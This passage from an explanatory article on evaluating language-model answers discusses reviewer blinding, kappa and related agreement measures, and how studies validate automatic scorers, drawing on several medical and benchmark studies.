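The median rating for the AI answers was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90). This is weak evidence that blinding doesn't matter, because much else changed between the stages. The questions were different, and physicians could ask each model up to ten questions per case in the unblinded stage, while trained researchers did the prompting in the blinded stage. Of the verified citations, 99% were relevant to the case in the unblinded stage, compared with 86% in the blinded stage. We can't tell from these data whether the physicians marked down answers they knew came from an AI and the more relevant citations made up for it.

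The study was also small. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect a difference of about half a point if ratings had a standard deviation of one point. Even a clear shift in ratings wouldn't distort a comparison between the three models if it affected them all equally.

The physicians' satisfaction didn't correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the citations, so blinding reviewers doesn't make their ratings a good measure of correctness. Reviewers also need questions they are qualified to answer. Ye and colleagues point out that physicians are poor judges of how empathetic patients will find an answer, and that patients can't be expected to judge its medical accuracy.

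### How often studies blind their reviewers

Only 41 of the 142 healthcare studies reviewed in *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* mentioned blinded evaluation. Most of the rest gave no information about blinding, though some of those may have used it. The review dates from 2024, so practice may have improved since. Ye and colleagues cite a separate review of 137 chatbot studies, which found that many described blinding poorly or not at all, but they give no count.

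Reporting is better in some areas of medicine. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that 44 of 52 trials reported blinded assessors. The 44 included all 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings, although five of the 18 didn't explain how they kept the assessors blind.

Sometimes a study can blind only part of its review. In *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines*, Yasser, Barakat and colleagues (2026) had three cancer surgeons rate answers to 70 questions about anaplastic thyroid cancer. The surgeons rated answers from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. ChatGPT 5 came out after that round, so they rated its answers later and knew the source.

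In a planned sensitivity analysis, the researchers repeated their analysis without ChatGPT 5, the only unblinded model. Gemini 2.5 Pro still ranked first and ChatGPT 4.1 last, but the order couldn't have changed because the four blinded models kept the same scores. The differences in accuracy remained significant (p = 0.004, compared with 0.007 before), so that finding didn't depend on including ChatGPT 5. The analysis can't resolve the obvious doubt about whether ChatGPT 5's median accuracy of 4.2 was fair.

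To answer that, the surgeons' ratings of ChatGPT 5 would need to be checked with a blinded comparison. New experts could rate its answers mixed with a sample from the other four models, with all branding removed. Rating the answers together would also address the possibility that the surgeons became stricter or more lenient between rounds.

### What kappa measures

Blinded reviewers can still disagree with one another, and kappa depends on more than how often they do. The earlier example, with 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.44, is the middle row below. In every row, two reviewers label 100 answers and agree on 90:

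| Both say promise | Only one says promise | Both say no promise | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 10 | 85 | 82% | 0.44 |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

(Each reviewer accounts for five of the ten disputed answers.) When promises are rare, two people who mostly say "no" will agree most of the time whatever they read, so kappa discounts most of that agreement. The resulting low value is useful, although people often call it a paradox. In the last row, the reviewers never agreed on any promise, which would be alarming in a study that counts promises.

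Kappa therefore depends on which answers the reviewers read. The bank's experts could get a high kappa on flagged answers and a low one on unflagged answers while working with equal care on both. A single kappa for the whole review would mostly reflect the mix of flagged and unflagged answers, so the bank should publish the counts for each group.

Kappa also falls faster than agreement. When Ye and colleagues tried out their tool, two people independently rated each of 16 studies. They agreed on 15 of the studies when rating how questions had been selected, for a kappa of 0.86, and on 11 when rating how the models' answers had been selected, for a kappa of only 0.30. Chance would have produced about 55% agreement in both cases.

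A narrow range of scores causes a similar problem for other measures. Yasser and colleagues first used the intraclass correlation, which compares differences between answers with differences between raters. It was only 0.34 to 0.44 because most scores fell between 3.7 and 4.6 out of 5. They then calculated Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance differently, and got 0.61 to 0.73 from the same ratings. For the relevance of Gemini's answers, the intraclass correlation was 0.00 and AC2 was 0.81.

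Yasser and colleagues regard AC2 as the more accurate picture, and it shows that the surgeons gave similar scores. But a correlation of zero means that those scores couldn't reliably separate Gemini's more relevant answers from its less relevant ones, which readers would need to know which answers to trust. Yasser and colleagues were right to report both measures rather than only the more favorable one.

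### Two oncologists and a deterministic scorer

In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions in cancer care. Of these, 1,586 come from the US guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network and 419 from published cases of colorectal cancer. A program with fixed rules marks each answer correct, partial or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer, using synonym lists, word overlap and drug names. The main finding is that for 845 of the decisions (42.1%), no model gave a correct answer.

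Two oncologists checked the scorer on 225 items. Each reviewed 125, including 25 that both of them saw. For each item they received the patient's details, the reference answer, the model's answer and the scorer's verdict, and they decided whether the verdict was appropriate. After excluding five judgements that were unsure or blank, the researchers found agreement with the scorer in 228 of 245 cases (93.1%). The published percentages imply these counts:

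| Scorer's verdict | Doctor A agreed | Doctor B agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41 of 43 | 34 of 40 |
| Partial | 73 of 75 | 71 of 78 |
| Incorrect | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Weighted kappa (95% interval) | 0.939 (0.870–0.985) | 0.790 (0.671–0.892) |

A weighted kappa treats a near miss as less serious than a complete contradiction. Here, "partial" against "correct" earns half credit.

These values are high, but the oncologists weren't blind to the verdict. When an answer is doubtful, it is easier for a reviewer to let the verdict stand than to find a reason to overrule it. The agreement may therefore be inflated, and nobody can tell by how much. The paper also credits two of its authors with clinical adjudication, so at least some of the reviewers probably knew what the study was meant to show.

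Zhang and colleagues argue that the reviewers remained free to disagree, and that anchoring the task on the scorer's judgement let two people cover 69 types of cancer. That is a good reason to show the reviewers the reference answer, since they were checking whether the program had applied it properly, but it doesn't justify showing them the program's verdict. The reviewers could have chosen correct, partial or incorrect themselves, and the researchers could have compared the labels afterwards without extra work.

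The two oncologists agreed with each other on 22 of the 25 shared items, with a weighted kappa of 0.757. This figure may be inflated too, since both had seen the same verdict. In all three disagreements, the scorer's verdict was "partial", Doctor A agreed with it, and Doctor B chose "correct". The researchers suggest that Doctor B was slightly more lenient. Over all the items, though, Doctor B lowered six verdicts and raised seven, so Doctor B seems to have been more willing to overrule the scorer in either direction rather than more lenient.

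Together, the oncologists lowered eight verdicts from correct to partial and raised nine from partial to correct. These changes nearly cancel, so they would hardly affect the average score. But the 42.1% figure depends only on correct answers that the scorer missed, because one correct answer from any model removes an item from the count.

Zhang and colleagues defend the 42.1% figure by noting that the oncologists endorsed all nine "incorrect" verdicts they saw. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 66%. More importantly, 481 of the 845 unsolved items had a "partial" verdict for all nine models, and the oncologists raised 9 of the 153 partial verdicts they judged (5.9%). If each of the nine partial verdicts on an item had an independent 5.9% chance of being too harsh, about two in five of those items would have at least one correct answer. The real share is probably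 much smaller, because the scorer's mistakes are likely to cluster on particular items and answers to the unsolved items averaged only 0.09 on the scorer's content scale of 0 to 1. Still, the review doesn't rule out that the true figure is noticeably lower than 42.1%.

Two other oncologists audited the reference answers for 80 of the unsolved items. They worked without seeing each other's judgements or any model output, so neither the models nor the scorer could influence them. Both called the reference answer wrong in 2 cases (2.5%, interval 0.7% to 8.7%), and at least one did in 3. Both could trace 76 of the 80 answers to the guidelines.

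This blinded check is much better, but it tests the reference answers, not whether the program was too strict when it compared a model's answer with a good reference. It shows that few of the sampled reference answers were plainly wrong, although reviewers could also call an answer "arguable". The sample also included only three of the 278 unsolved colorectal cases. For these cases, the reference is whatever treatment the patient's doctors chose, and the researchers say that reference answers did markedly worse in this group.

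The study lacks a check in which oncologists review the models' answers to unsolved items without seeing the verdicts. For the same 80 items, they would have 720 answers to review. If each answer took the two minutes that the researchers assume per item, each reviewer would need 24 hours.

### Cases that reviewers can't decide

In the oncology review, only 5 of 250 judgements were unsure or blank. Reviewers who can't see the scorer's verdict may leave many more cases open, as in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026). That paper studies systems that choose which model should answer a question, and it scores answers with programs that extract the final answer and compare it with a key.

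Three unpaid contributors checked 60 responses, half to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and half to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Each response went to two of them. They saw the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the score, the model's name or each other's judgements. Chen left the responses unedited and notes that they may contain clues about the model. Only two matching, definite judgements counted as a decision:

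| | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Responses reviewed | 30 | 30 |
| Decided | 26 | 11 |
| Decided and matching the scorer | 26 | 11 |
| Undecided | 4 | 19 |

The scorer matched the human review on every decided case in both benchmarks, but "100% agreement" would be misleading for GPQA-Diamond because 19 of the 30 responses were undecided. The scorer could be right on as few as 11 of the 30 (37%) or as many as all of them. For GSM8K, the range is 87% to 100%.

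The decided cases are probably the easy ones, where a program is also least likely to go wrong. On the GPQA-Diamond responses, 15 of the 19 undecided pairs had one definite judgement and one "unresolved", three had two "unresolved", and in one the reviewers contradicted each other. The reviewers' reasons included limited knowledge of the subject, doubts about whether a response was complete, and ambiguous questions or reference answers. A specialist could resolve some of these cases, but not those where the question itself is ambiguous.

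Chen had planned up to ten follow-up judgements per contributor but dropped them after seeing how often the contributors agreed. Chen had not yet compared the contributors' labels with the scores, so the decision couldn't have been made to protect the scorer. Chen also kept all 60 cases in the report and doesn't claim that the check validates the scorer in general.

Undecided cases can distort a comparison most when one arm has more of them. In the earlier example, the two experts who read the bank's flagged answers disagreed on 10 from arm A and 45 from arm B. Depending on how those 55 are settled, arm B's rate of promises could be anywhere from 0.5 points below arm A's to 5.0 points above it. The bank should therefore publish the number of disagreements in each arm.
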